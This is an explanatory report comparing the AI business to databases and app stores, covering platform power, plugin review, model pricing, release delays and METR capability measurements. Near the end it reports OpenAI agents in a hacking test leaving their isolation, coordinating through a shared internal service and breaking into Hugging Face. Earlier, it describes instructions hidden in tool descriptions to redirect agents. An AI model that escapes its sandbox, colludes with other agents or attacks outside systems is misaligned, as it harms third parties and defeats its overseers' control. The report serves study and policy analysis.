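On 14 June 2026 Nadella posted a long essay on X titled "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". By "ecosystem" he meant the many firms that build on and around frontier models. He feared a world in which companies in every sector end up "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". The essay drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*.

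He meant political instability. Business Today (2026) reports that he compared AI to the first wave of globalisation, when outsourcing improved the aggregate economic figures but hollowed out whole industries, with lasting social and political consequences. He thought society would not accept an AI economy that did the same. His remedy, which he also gave Stratechery that month, was that each organisation should own what its AI systems learn.

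Nadella's essay combines the two versions of the app-store story, arguing that others can prosper on a platform and that its owner should want them to, because otherwise it will lose public consent. But outsourcing, his own example, hollowed out industries and still continued for decades, which makes it weak evidence that such arrangements aren't "stable". Similarly, developers have complained about Apple's commission for years, but most have stayed because the customers are there. If an arrangement can be unfair to the firms that depend on it and still last a long time, governments can't count on AI companies to share the gains merely to protect themselves.

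Waters (2026) calls Nadella's central sentence "a warning, a pitch and a map of Microsoft's preferred future". Ojha argues more bluntly in *Satya’s Convenient Truth* that Microsoft's chief executive could hardly say anything else about ecosystems, because Microsoft owns the place where employees work, developers build and data sits. Ojha still thinks Nadella is probably right. Nadella's advice could be right and still serve Microsoft, since a firm that followed it would depend less on the model's maker and more on the company running the workplace software around it, which in many offices is Microsoft.

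### Zuckerberg's quarrel with Apple

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the app-store comparison as a warning in his July 2024 letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta was then releasing its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. In a passage that Siegler quotes, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta did this because it needed to be sure it was not "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem where they can restrict what we build".

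Zuckerberg said that building Meta's services within the limits of what Apple would allow had been formative, and in the part that Gruber (2024) reproduces he objected to "the way they tax developers" and to Apple's "arbitrary rules". His argument is that Apple controlled the platform Meta needed to reach people's phones and used that control to charge developers and restrict what they could build. Whoever owns the best closed AI model could treat the firms that build on it in the same way. The owner of an open-weight model has much less power, because a firm that has downloaded the parameters can keep running them if the developer raises its prices or changes its mind.

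Apple had power over app developers because, for most of the store's history, a company that wanted to put an app on an iPhone had to go through Apple. A company that dislikes one AI developer's terms can try another developer's model, so the comparison holds only if the alternatives are much worse or switching is very difficult. Zuckerberg cited the victory of Linux, the open operating system, over commercial versions of Unix. Gruber, who writes about Apple, thought programming languages might be a better comparison, since there are dozens of them and all are open. He also believed that language models have no "moat", or lasting advantage that keeps rivals out, and that there is therefore little reason to rely on closed ones. That supports Zuckerberg's choice of open models but undercuts his reason for it, because a supplier without a moat would lose its customers if it behaved as Apple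 did.

Zuckerberg repeated the point in 2025. According to AppleInsider, he said Apple's arbitrary rules were one reason "why developers really want to use open models", and priced access to Llama through Meta's own service at cost. That July, however, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as its systems approached superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, citing safety. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model that can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card, and pledged to open a version of Muse Spark as well, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" for helping "foreign labs" and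 published an essay in favour of distributing AI broadly.

A firm that had chosen Meta in 2024 to avoid depending on a closed supplier found less than two years later that Meta's new model was closed. It could keep the Llama versions it had downloaded, a protection no iPhone developer has, but it had no right to the next model. Meta's safety reasons may well have been good, but Meta still decided whether to open a model, just as Apple sets the rules for its App Store.

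### Tolls, rankings and copies

A platform owner is a gatekeeper if other firms must go through it to reach customers. Critics of app stores accuse gatekeepers of charging for access, ranking their own products above competitors' and copying products that sell well. OpenAI's rules and record give some idea of how each complaint applies to AI.

OpenAI takes little from sales through ChatGPT so far, because purchases of physical goods normally happen on the seller's own website. But its rules bar developers from charging ChatGPT users a fee or surcharge that they don't charge elsewhere. If OpenAI introduced a commission and kept this rule, a shop could not add the cost to ChatGPT orders alone. It would have to absorb the commission or raise its prices for everyone, including customers who had never used ChatGPT.

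Ranking is harder to observe in a chatbot than in a store like Apple's, where outsiders can see the search results as a list. OpenAI may feature well-designed apps more prominently in the directory and suggest them in conversation, and it forbids developers to write descriptions that push the model to prefer their plugin over another. That rule doesn't cover how often the model should use anyone's plugin instead of answering by itself. Digiday found that a request for cosmetics advice did not bring up Sephora's app unless the user had already found, installed and called on it. Jason Goldberg of the advertising group Publicis said that "none of that traffic is available to the app" unless the brand builds its own recognition.

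OpenAI has already copied a service that developers were selling. According to Gizmodo, it added PDF analysis to ChatGPT and displaced their products. Irena Cronin, who runs the consultancy Infinite Retina, saw the GPT Store as a way for OpenAI to bring in-house services that others had been offering outside its control, according to Fast Company Middle East. Under OpenAI's current guidelines, a plugin should provide something that OpenAI's products can't already do natively, and it must keep meeting the guidelines to stay listed. Read literally, this means that each new ability of ChatGPT could disqualify the plugins that used to supply it.

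OpenAI nevertheless doesn't control other companies' access to their customers, which is what would make it a gatekeeper. Spotify and Booking.com can reach their customers without ChatGPT, and partners were able to withhold functions and customer data from it. Goldberg asked why a brand would build for a platform "that could take it away from you whenever they want" when it could build for one it owns. His firm advises brands on their marketing, so he has some interest in keeping them independent, but few companies could have rejected the iPhone for that reason. He also reported that many brands care more about being mentioned in ChatGPT's ordinary answers than about having an app. If customers find brands through those answers, an AI company's power over other firms will resemble a search engine's control over its results more than an app store's control over its apps.

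### What each version asks of governments

Someone who holds the hopeful version will usually want governments to leave the store alone. The owner has a reason to keep out fraud and dangerous products, because customers who get hurt will stop buying. It also knows its system better than an official would. On this view, a law might require someone to review AI products before they are listed, but private reviewers can do this.

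The gatekeeper version of the comparison leads to duties on the platform's owner. An access duty would require the owner to admit any developer who meets published conditions. An interoperability duty would require it to let other firms' products connect to its own, and perhaps to let customers take their data elsewhere. A ban on self-preferencing would stop it from favouring its own products.

Competition scholars and lobbyists developed these positions in the dispute over phones, and most of the lobbyists have money at stake. The Coalition for App Fairness, whose founding members include Epic Games and Spotify, campaigns for such duties. Both companies have fought Apple over commissions. ACT | The App Association, which presents itself as the voice of small developers but has long received funding from Apple, opposes the duties and argues that Apple's review gives customers the confidence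 to try an unknown firm's app. The legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued in a 2019 law review article for separating the two businesses altogether, so that a dominant platform could not compete with the firms that depend on it. She reasoned that a company with that conflict of interest will always find ways to favour itself and that officials will struggle to catch it.

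Interoperability is the easiest duty to apply to AI because some of it already exists. A GPT works only inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI built its later apps on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and designed them to run in any product that adopts it. Lawmakers could require such a standard without deciding what a model is.

A ban on self-preferencing would be much harder to apply. Apple favours itself if it lists its own music service above Spotify for no good reason, and an investigator can compare the two listings. If ChatGPT answers a question about which moisturiser suits dry skin, OpenAI has arguably favoured its own product over Sephora's app. But customers are paying for answers, and a rule that made ChatGPT hand every such question to a shop would make it a worse product. Khan's separation meets the same difficulty. A government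 can order a company to sell either phones or music, but it can't easily order one to sell a model that doesn't do what other firms' apps do, because the model's usefulness comes from being able to do many jobs.

### Apple, Grok and private regulation

Private review lets an app store put pressure on an AI company without waiting for new laws. In 2026, according to NBC News, Apple threatened to remove Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from the App Store because users were making sexualised images of real people with it. Apple could rely on its published guidelines, which already banned overtly sexual material.

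The threat had force because removal would have stopped new customers from installing Grok on an iPhone. It would not have changed the model, which runs on xAI's computers and is also available through a website and Musk's social network, X. Apple's reviewers can examine the program when a developer submits an ordinary app, but with Grok they can examine only the app and have no access to the model's parameters. xAI can also alter the model at any time without submitting a new app. The reviewers can therefore try some prompts before approving an update, but after that they depend largely on complaints.

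Apple was also poorly placed to judge its own neutrality. It earns commission on subscriptions sold through the app, which is a reason to be lenient, but xAI had sued it in 2025 for allegedly favouring ChatGPT in the store, which might look like a reason to be harsh. A public regulator would normally have to publish its reasons and defend them in court, whereas a developer who disagrees with Apple's reviewers first appeals to Apple.

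Private review helped here because the harm appeared in the product's output and the company wanted to stay on people's phones. A government could reasonably welcome that help, but it could not rely on private review for an AI system that a bank or laboratory runs on its own servers, because that customer does not get the system through an app store.

### What a store's review would miss

If Apple wants to compete with the sleep-tracking app it distributes, its engineers have to write another one. A company with a general model doesn't have to build a separate app. Once a user can export a month of sleep data and ask the model what is wrong, the model does much of what the two developers were charging for, even if nobody at the AI company has heard of them. The developers keep whatever the model can't supply, such as the recordings from a watch. Rules against copying fit this situation badly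 because they are designed for cases where the platform's owner picked out a successful product and imitated it, whereas a model may acquire the ability while being trained for something else.

Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, told Digiday that apps in a chatbot could become easier to use, but it would still be unclear whether they improve on what the AI does without them. iPhone owners didn't face that question in 2008, because a phone without apps couldn't do very much.

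The other large difference is timing. Apple reviews an app when its developer wants to release it, which is early enough because an unreleased sleep tracker on the developer's laptop can't hurt anyone else. An AI agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as models did in 2026 when they broke into other companies' systems. A store-style check just before release would have come too late to prevent this. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, cited the break-ins when he challenged Zuckerberg's August essay. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control a system far more capable than people, according to Fortune (2026).

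Review before release would also be the last check on an open-weight model, because nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have copied, whereas Apple can remove an app from sale and stop its updates. Releasing open weights, Zuckerberg's remedy for gatekeeping, thus removes the control that people who favour review want to use. A government that takes both halves of the app-store comparison seriously has to decide how much protection from gatekeepers to give up for the protection that review offers, or the reverse.

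### The case for a marketplace of tools

Supporters of the comparison can answer that it has always fit agents better than models. An agent that books a trip needs connections to an airline, a hotel and a bank. Somebody has to check that these connections are genuine, because a person planning a holiday won't read the code.

One reason to check apps carefully is that a model receives the description of each tool as part of its input, so a dishonest developer can hide instructions there to try to redirect the agent. OpenAI forbids this, along with attempts to obtain secrets or override safeguards, even when the instructions are encoded. Developers must also label each tool to show whether it only reads information, whether it could do something irreversible such as deleting a file, and whether it reaches beyond a private account to the open internet.

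OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a review process similar to Apple's. The developer proves its identity and uploads a package, and automated checks scan it. If the plugin connects to an outside server, the developer also supplies a test account, a video, five situations in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. A review team decides, and the developer can appeal a rejection by email. After publication, OpenAI scans the server every day and holds back any changed tool description that fails the checks, because a developer could otherwise get a harmless tool approved and then alter it.

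The rules that people propose for app stores would need little change to apply to a directory like this. Published conditions, reasons for a rejection and an independent appeal would mean much the same to a plugin developer as to an app developer. But once a user has added several connectors, Claude uses the prompt to select which of them can handle the request, so equal treatment in the directory would achieve little if the model consistently chose one company's tool.

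The directory also doesn't have to belong to the company that makes the model. If OpenAI rejects a plugin, its developer can still offer the same MCP connection in other products that support the standard, whereas a developer whose iPhone app is rejected by Apple usually has to rewrite it for a different kind of phone.

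## Market data: are AI models becoming interchangeable?

A plugin developer whom OpenAI turns away can offer the same connection in another company's product, but that only helps if customers use that product too. The two comparisons lead to different forecasts about whether they will. If AI models are like databases, the price of a model of a given quality should fall, more companies should sell models that good, buyers should switch freely, and profit should move to the firms that build on the models, as Evans expected. If AI companies are like app-store owners, a few of them should keep the customers and take a cut of what everyone else earns, which is roughly what Nadella warned about.

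The history of databases complicates the first forecast. In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach writes that Oracle won through its sales force, its support contracts and customers who found it hard to leave, not because it had the best engine. Microsoft competed by bundling its own database with Windows Server at a lower price. Database engines could therefore become very similar while their sellers kept their customers. Dubach still expects applications to gain more than model companies, but on his account test scores can't settle the matter, because customers may stay with a supplier whose product is no better than its rivals'.

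### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers may publish only their most favorable results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

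These figures are for individual models, and a company keeps its lead when its new model overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 until o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days in a row. In 2025, its o3-pro led for 58 days and GPT-5 for another 61 before GPT-5 Pro overtook it. A customer who stayed with OpenAI through either period would have had the top-scoring model throughout.

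Epoch also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. In its June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and the margin of uncertainty around each score was more than ten points wide. A near-tie like this is better evidence of interchangeability than rapid turnover, since a buyer could have picked either model and expected about the same general ability. The two may still have differed in how well they did a particular job, because different strengths can produce the same overall score.

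Only a few companies take turns at the top. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and tracks their prices, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on its own index in early September. Several strong suppliers are enough for price competition, but they are far from the huge variety that Evans mentioned as one possible outcome.

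### The distance to open-weight models

In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they found the most recent date on which that day's best open-weight model would not have been significantly worse than the leading model. The average lag was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must have a strictly higher estimated score than the model it is catching. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

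Both estimates may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also found that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

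A few months' delay matters a great deal to some buyers and hardly at all to others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work, though it caused a sensation in January 2025. Epoch AI reports in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that open models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. It infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without continually improving its models.

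### Why prices fall and bills rise

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Price per token is a misleading measure of cost, because some models produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore worked out what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted this equation:

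```
log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time
```

The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts more than one from 50% to 55%. The term *c* gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main results cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model.

| Benchmark | Price of a fixed score falls each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only |
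|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models |

A factor below 1 would mean that prices rose, so the software result is compatible with no improvement. That result is based on only 13 data points.

The last column helps to separate the effects of competition and technical progress. Anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model, so sellers can add little markup, and a fall in its price mostly reflects lower costs. On the science questions, prices fell almost as fast for open-weight models alone as for all models together, so most of that fall came from better methods and chips rather than thinner margins. The gap between the two groups is much larger on mathematics, which suggests that competition contributed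 more there. This matters for the database forecast. Commoditisation would make models cheaper, but a monopolist might also cut prices when its costs fall tenfold, so lower prices don't prove that models are becoming commodities.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can hold at once. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

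Suppose two firms each spend $1,000 a month on AI. One uses it to sort invoices and needs no more ability than it has now. If the price of that ability kept falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the firm would pay between $100 and $200 a month after a year. The other always wants the best model for difficult research, and its monthly bill would grow to between $3,000 and $18,000. The first firm is buying something increasingly like a database. The second depends on the few companies that have the newest models and gains little from the falling price of last year's ability.

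Open and closed models divide the market in much the same way. In November 2025, most of the best-value models on the science questions at low and medium prices were open-weight, while most of the top-scoring models were closed.

### The price of one job

The table below shows the price of a job in which a model reads one million tokens of documents and writes 200,000 tokens of analysis. The first three rows use list prices from mtslive's *7/9*, a newsletter on the July 2026 release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came in three sizes. Each hosting company sets its own price for an open-weight model, so the last row assumes a tenth of the price of the largest GPT-5.6. Bersin says Microsoft similarly designed its own MAI models to cost a tenth as much as frontier models.

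| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $5.00 | $6.00 | $11.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2.50 | $3.00 | $5.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $1.00 | $1.20 | $2.20 |
| Open-weight model (assumed price) | $0.50 / $3 | $0.50 | $0.60 | $1.10 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is $9.90. If the cheaper model needed three times as many tokens to write its analysis, its total would rise to $2.30, still about a fifth of Sol's.

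*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares the quality of models in mid-June using version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. Using one version matters because the company changes the tests between versions. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model, scored 60. GLM-5.2 matched what GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier.

The value of nine points depends on the cost of a mistake. If a failed job takes an employee an hour to fix, at $50 an hour, the extra $9.90 is worth paying only if the better model prevents about one failure in every five jobs. If a failure means a lawsuit, preventing one in every ten thousand jobs might be enough. A company could sensibly use both kinds of model for different work, so the two can compete for some jobs and hardly at all for others.

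### Who actually switches

The most dramatic figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models. An analysis by Exponential View, described in MBI Deep Dives' *Defending the Enterprise Castle from the Model Layer*, found that the combined share of OpenRouter's weekly tokens going to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to about 33% within a year. Open-weight models gained nearly all of the lost share. But people use OpenRouter because they want to choose between models, so they are probably among the most willing to switch. The figures reflect the behavior of price-conscious customers better than that of the market as a whole.

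Other evidence that customers switch models is patchier. *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, a June 2026 news briefing from Transformer, reports that ChatGPT has fallen below half of the market, losing share mainly to Gemini and partly to Claude. The Pentagon said that more than two-thirds of the department had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers'. Because government departments may change suppliers for political reasons, this is stronger evidence that a very large customer can leave than that the replacement is just as good.

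Microsoft was reportedly considering DeepSeek V4 for Copilot Cowork, an office agent that ran on more expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This case is more informative because Microsoft's reason was cost. Yet ByteDance, which makes its own AI models, was reportedly spending more than $1 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Microsoft. It would have little reason to buy them if models were fully interchangeable.

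None of these figures measures how many ordinary companies use several models or how often they change models. Counting suppliers would not show how easily a company can switch, because one firm may use three models for different work and find each hard to replace, while another may be able to replace its only model in an afternoon. How hard it is to switch probably depends on how much the firm has built around the model. In a July 2026 essay, Nadella extended his earlier advice, urging companies to keep the software that directs an agent's work separate from any particular model. MBI Deep Dives doubts that large companies are well equipped to do this.

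### Where the money goes

Volume and revenue can give opposite impressions of which models lead the market. If expensive closed models handled a third of all tokens and the rest cost a tenth as much per token, the closed models would still collect about 83% of the revenue. The investor Gavin Baker, whom MBI Deep Dives quotes, believes that cheap and mostly open models probably handle most of the volume, but that most of the economic value still goes to the most intelligent models.

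Much of what outsiders know about AI companies' revenue comes from leaks and estimates, not company announcements. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was more than $65 billion in August 2026. If that is roughly right, customers are still paying a great deal for closed models even though capable open-weight ones are available.

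OpenAI's figures show that a model company can make money on each customer and still lose money overall. According to Transformer, OpenAI had a gross margin of 39% in the first quarter of 2026, slightly higher than the year before, but still used up $3.7 billion in cash. Financial data that the writer Ed Zitron shared with the *Financial Times* showed that OpenAI's revenue now exceeded the cost of serving its customers. The company still lost $39 billion in 2025, although $30 billion of that was a charge from changing its corporate form. The higher gross margin is consistent with what Dylan Patel told Nadella about rising margins, but one company's results over a year are weak evidence.

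The database forecast is more accurate about the value of applications. SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a coding tool that became popular using other companies' models. But the buyer also develops models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are moving into applications too, with consulting ventures that place their engineers alongside a customer's staff and legal products that compete with specialists such as Harvey. Profit may well move to applications but stay with the model companies, which Oracle's history gives little reason to expect.

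The profit may also go to whoever owns the data centres. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Dubach (2025) put the spending at $400 billion and expected it to give these firms "competitive positioning rather than monopoly". Even an interchangeable product, such as oil, can be very profitable when supply is short. Baker argues that a shift to cheaper models would increase total use and move profit from AI developers to companies that provide computing power. Some of those companies also own models and sell office software, so they could gain wherever the profit ends up.

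### Dean Ball's argument about delays

If rivals catch up within months, a developer can charge a premium only for those months. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, based an argument about government policy on this in June 2026. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that developers recover "a significant fraction" of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release. Competitors then arrive and margins shrink, he argued. "Every week of delay" therefore uses up time that developers need to cover their costs.

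The American government had just delayed two releases. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 that month, and Anthropic withdrew the model. According to Evans (2026), the government then let Anthropic offer its newest models to about 100 named American companies and agencies. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*). It released the model generally on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies.

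An executive order had asked developers for a 30-day review before release. If a developer can charge a premium for a new model for four months, which is about how far open-weight models lag, the review would take up a quarter of that time. If the premium lasts only seven weeks, which is how long a typical model leads Epoch's index, the review would take up about 60%. The 13 days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited release would take up 11% of the longer period or 27% of the shorter one. These rough estimates are upper limits, because the approved partners could still be paying customers.

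The calculation also assumes that competitors keep advancing while the developer waits. If every American developer faces the same review, none falls behind the others, and the danger would come from abroad. Zvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, expected Chinese models, which he put about nine months behind, to start closing the gap immediately if American releases were always slow. But competitors learn partly from released models, including by training on their output, so delaying a release could slow some of them too.

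Ball was about to join OpenAI as its head of strategic futures, and OpenAI would benefit from shorter reviews. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* reports that he also objected to the executive order itself, which he said had created an involuntary licensing system without clear safety standards. A review with a fixed length and published tests would address much of that complaint, since a company could plan its spending and release date around it. The company would still lose the weeks spent in review. Developers might make up for that loss by charging more at the start, and MBI Deep Dives expects the newest models to become very expensive if leads stay this short.

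The AI business, as Ball describes it, doesn't closely resemble databases or app stores. Oracle could sell much the same database engine for years, and Apple keeps collecting its commission after a competitor releases a better phone. On Ball's account, an AI developer has to earn its money from a model quickly and then start again with a new one. Each week of delay therefore costs the developer money, which gives it a strong incentive to finish safety tests early. That is a reason not to leave the timing of those tests entirely to developers.

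### Interchangeable products can still be dangerous

Ammonium nitrate is a commodity fertiliser that differs little between suppliers, and farmers buy it largely on price. Many governments still restrict who can buy it because people can make explosives from it. The number of suppliers and their profit margins are irrelevant to that decision.

Competition can make AI models cheaper without making them less dangerous. Suppose five companies sell models that can all find serious flaws in software, and competition has brought the price down to a few cents. A competition authority might be satisfied, but the models could help an attacker as much as they could when only one company had them and charged far more, and more people could now afford the attack. If the lag of four to six months between closed and open-weight models holds, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January could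 be in an open-weight one between May and July. The American government could get Fable 5 withdrawn because one company controlled access to it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

Commoditisation affects which rules are practical. A government can inspect three frontier developers, but enforcing a model-level rule on fifty, some of them abroad, is much harder. Officials may then have to rely more on rules for particular uses or on controlling access to computing power. Thin margins could also leave less money for safety testing, particularly if customers can't tell a carefully tested model from a poorly tested one and so won't pay extra for the testing.

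## Tests and incidents: what AI agents do that databases and app stores do not

Critics of both comparisons say that frontier systems are general and act on their own. A system can have one of these properties without the other. A computer worm spreads by itself but does only one thing, while a language model without tools can discuss almost anything but changes nothing until someone acts on its output. Agents are supposed to have both properties. Prices and market shares don't show what a model will do once it is connected to other software, so the evidence that agents have both comes from tests that developers and outside evaluators ran in 2026, and from several break-ins during those tests.

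### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. People do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them. It then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In simplified form, the original calculation assumes this:

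```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(-b × (log h - log t)))
```

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If a model's horizon is four hours and *b* is 1, using natural logarithms, it would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. An employer who needed 80% reliability would have to limit this model to tasks of an hour or less, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the employer can safely leave the model alone for four hours.

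The time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. At that rate, if a law took two years to pass, agents would by then be able to complete tasks 64 times as long as they could when drafting began.

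That multiple is less reliable than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while outside that range difficulty does rise steadily. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth on the chart may have come from AI systems passing through this easier range.

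Once a model completes nearly every task in the set, METR also can't tell whether its horizon is a few days or a few months. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but it had to rely on estimates of how long people would need for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

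In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Developers can train a model on code by checking automatically whether the code works, but they have no such check for whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of large claims about AI, said the results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

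Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them. He says new data from OpenAI and Google on their own employees' use of AI show much shorter time horizons on real work. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The two sets of results are compatible, since an agent may do well on a self-contained problem and badly on one that depends on what a colleague said last week. Naam's figures are probably the better guide for a company deciding how many people to hire.

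Naam calls agents' real-world capabilities "impressive", and he and METR disagree about how long a job an agent can finish. That disagreement matters less for the comparison with databases, because a database has no job to finish once it has returned the rows. It is more doubtful that agents are general. On this evidence they are broad but uneven, strong where a computer can mark the answer and weak where someone has to exercise judgement.

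### AI systems in AI research

AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

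Anthropic's own employees gave far higher figures, estimating in informal polls on the company's messaging system that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI contributed to research mainly by assisting people, rather than by working fully autonomously. The study is therefore better evidence that AI speeds up AI development than that AI conducts it on its own.

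Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

Zvi is much more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, less than a year away. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its finding of one somewhat more credible. But his extrapolation depends on METR's finding that nothing was likely to slow progress over the next 12 months, and METR told readers that it had no confidence in that finding.

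A regulator who relied on the database comparison would probably not look for any of this, because a list of regulated uses is unlikely to include a developer using a model to write the next model's training code. One who relied on the app-store comparison would wait for a submission, while the acceleration takes place inside the company, partly through models it hasn't released.

### The attack on Hugging Face

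In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task required an agent to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions allowed the agent to exploit only one specified weakness in each program. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

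Many of the tasks couldn't be done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the developers of ExploitGym estimate the specified weakness is useless in 30% to 40% of them. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, produced the report after six days at OpenAI. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in an internal service that all the agents shared, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

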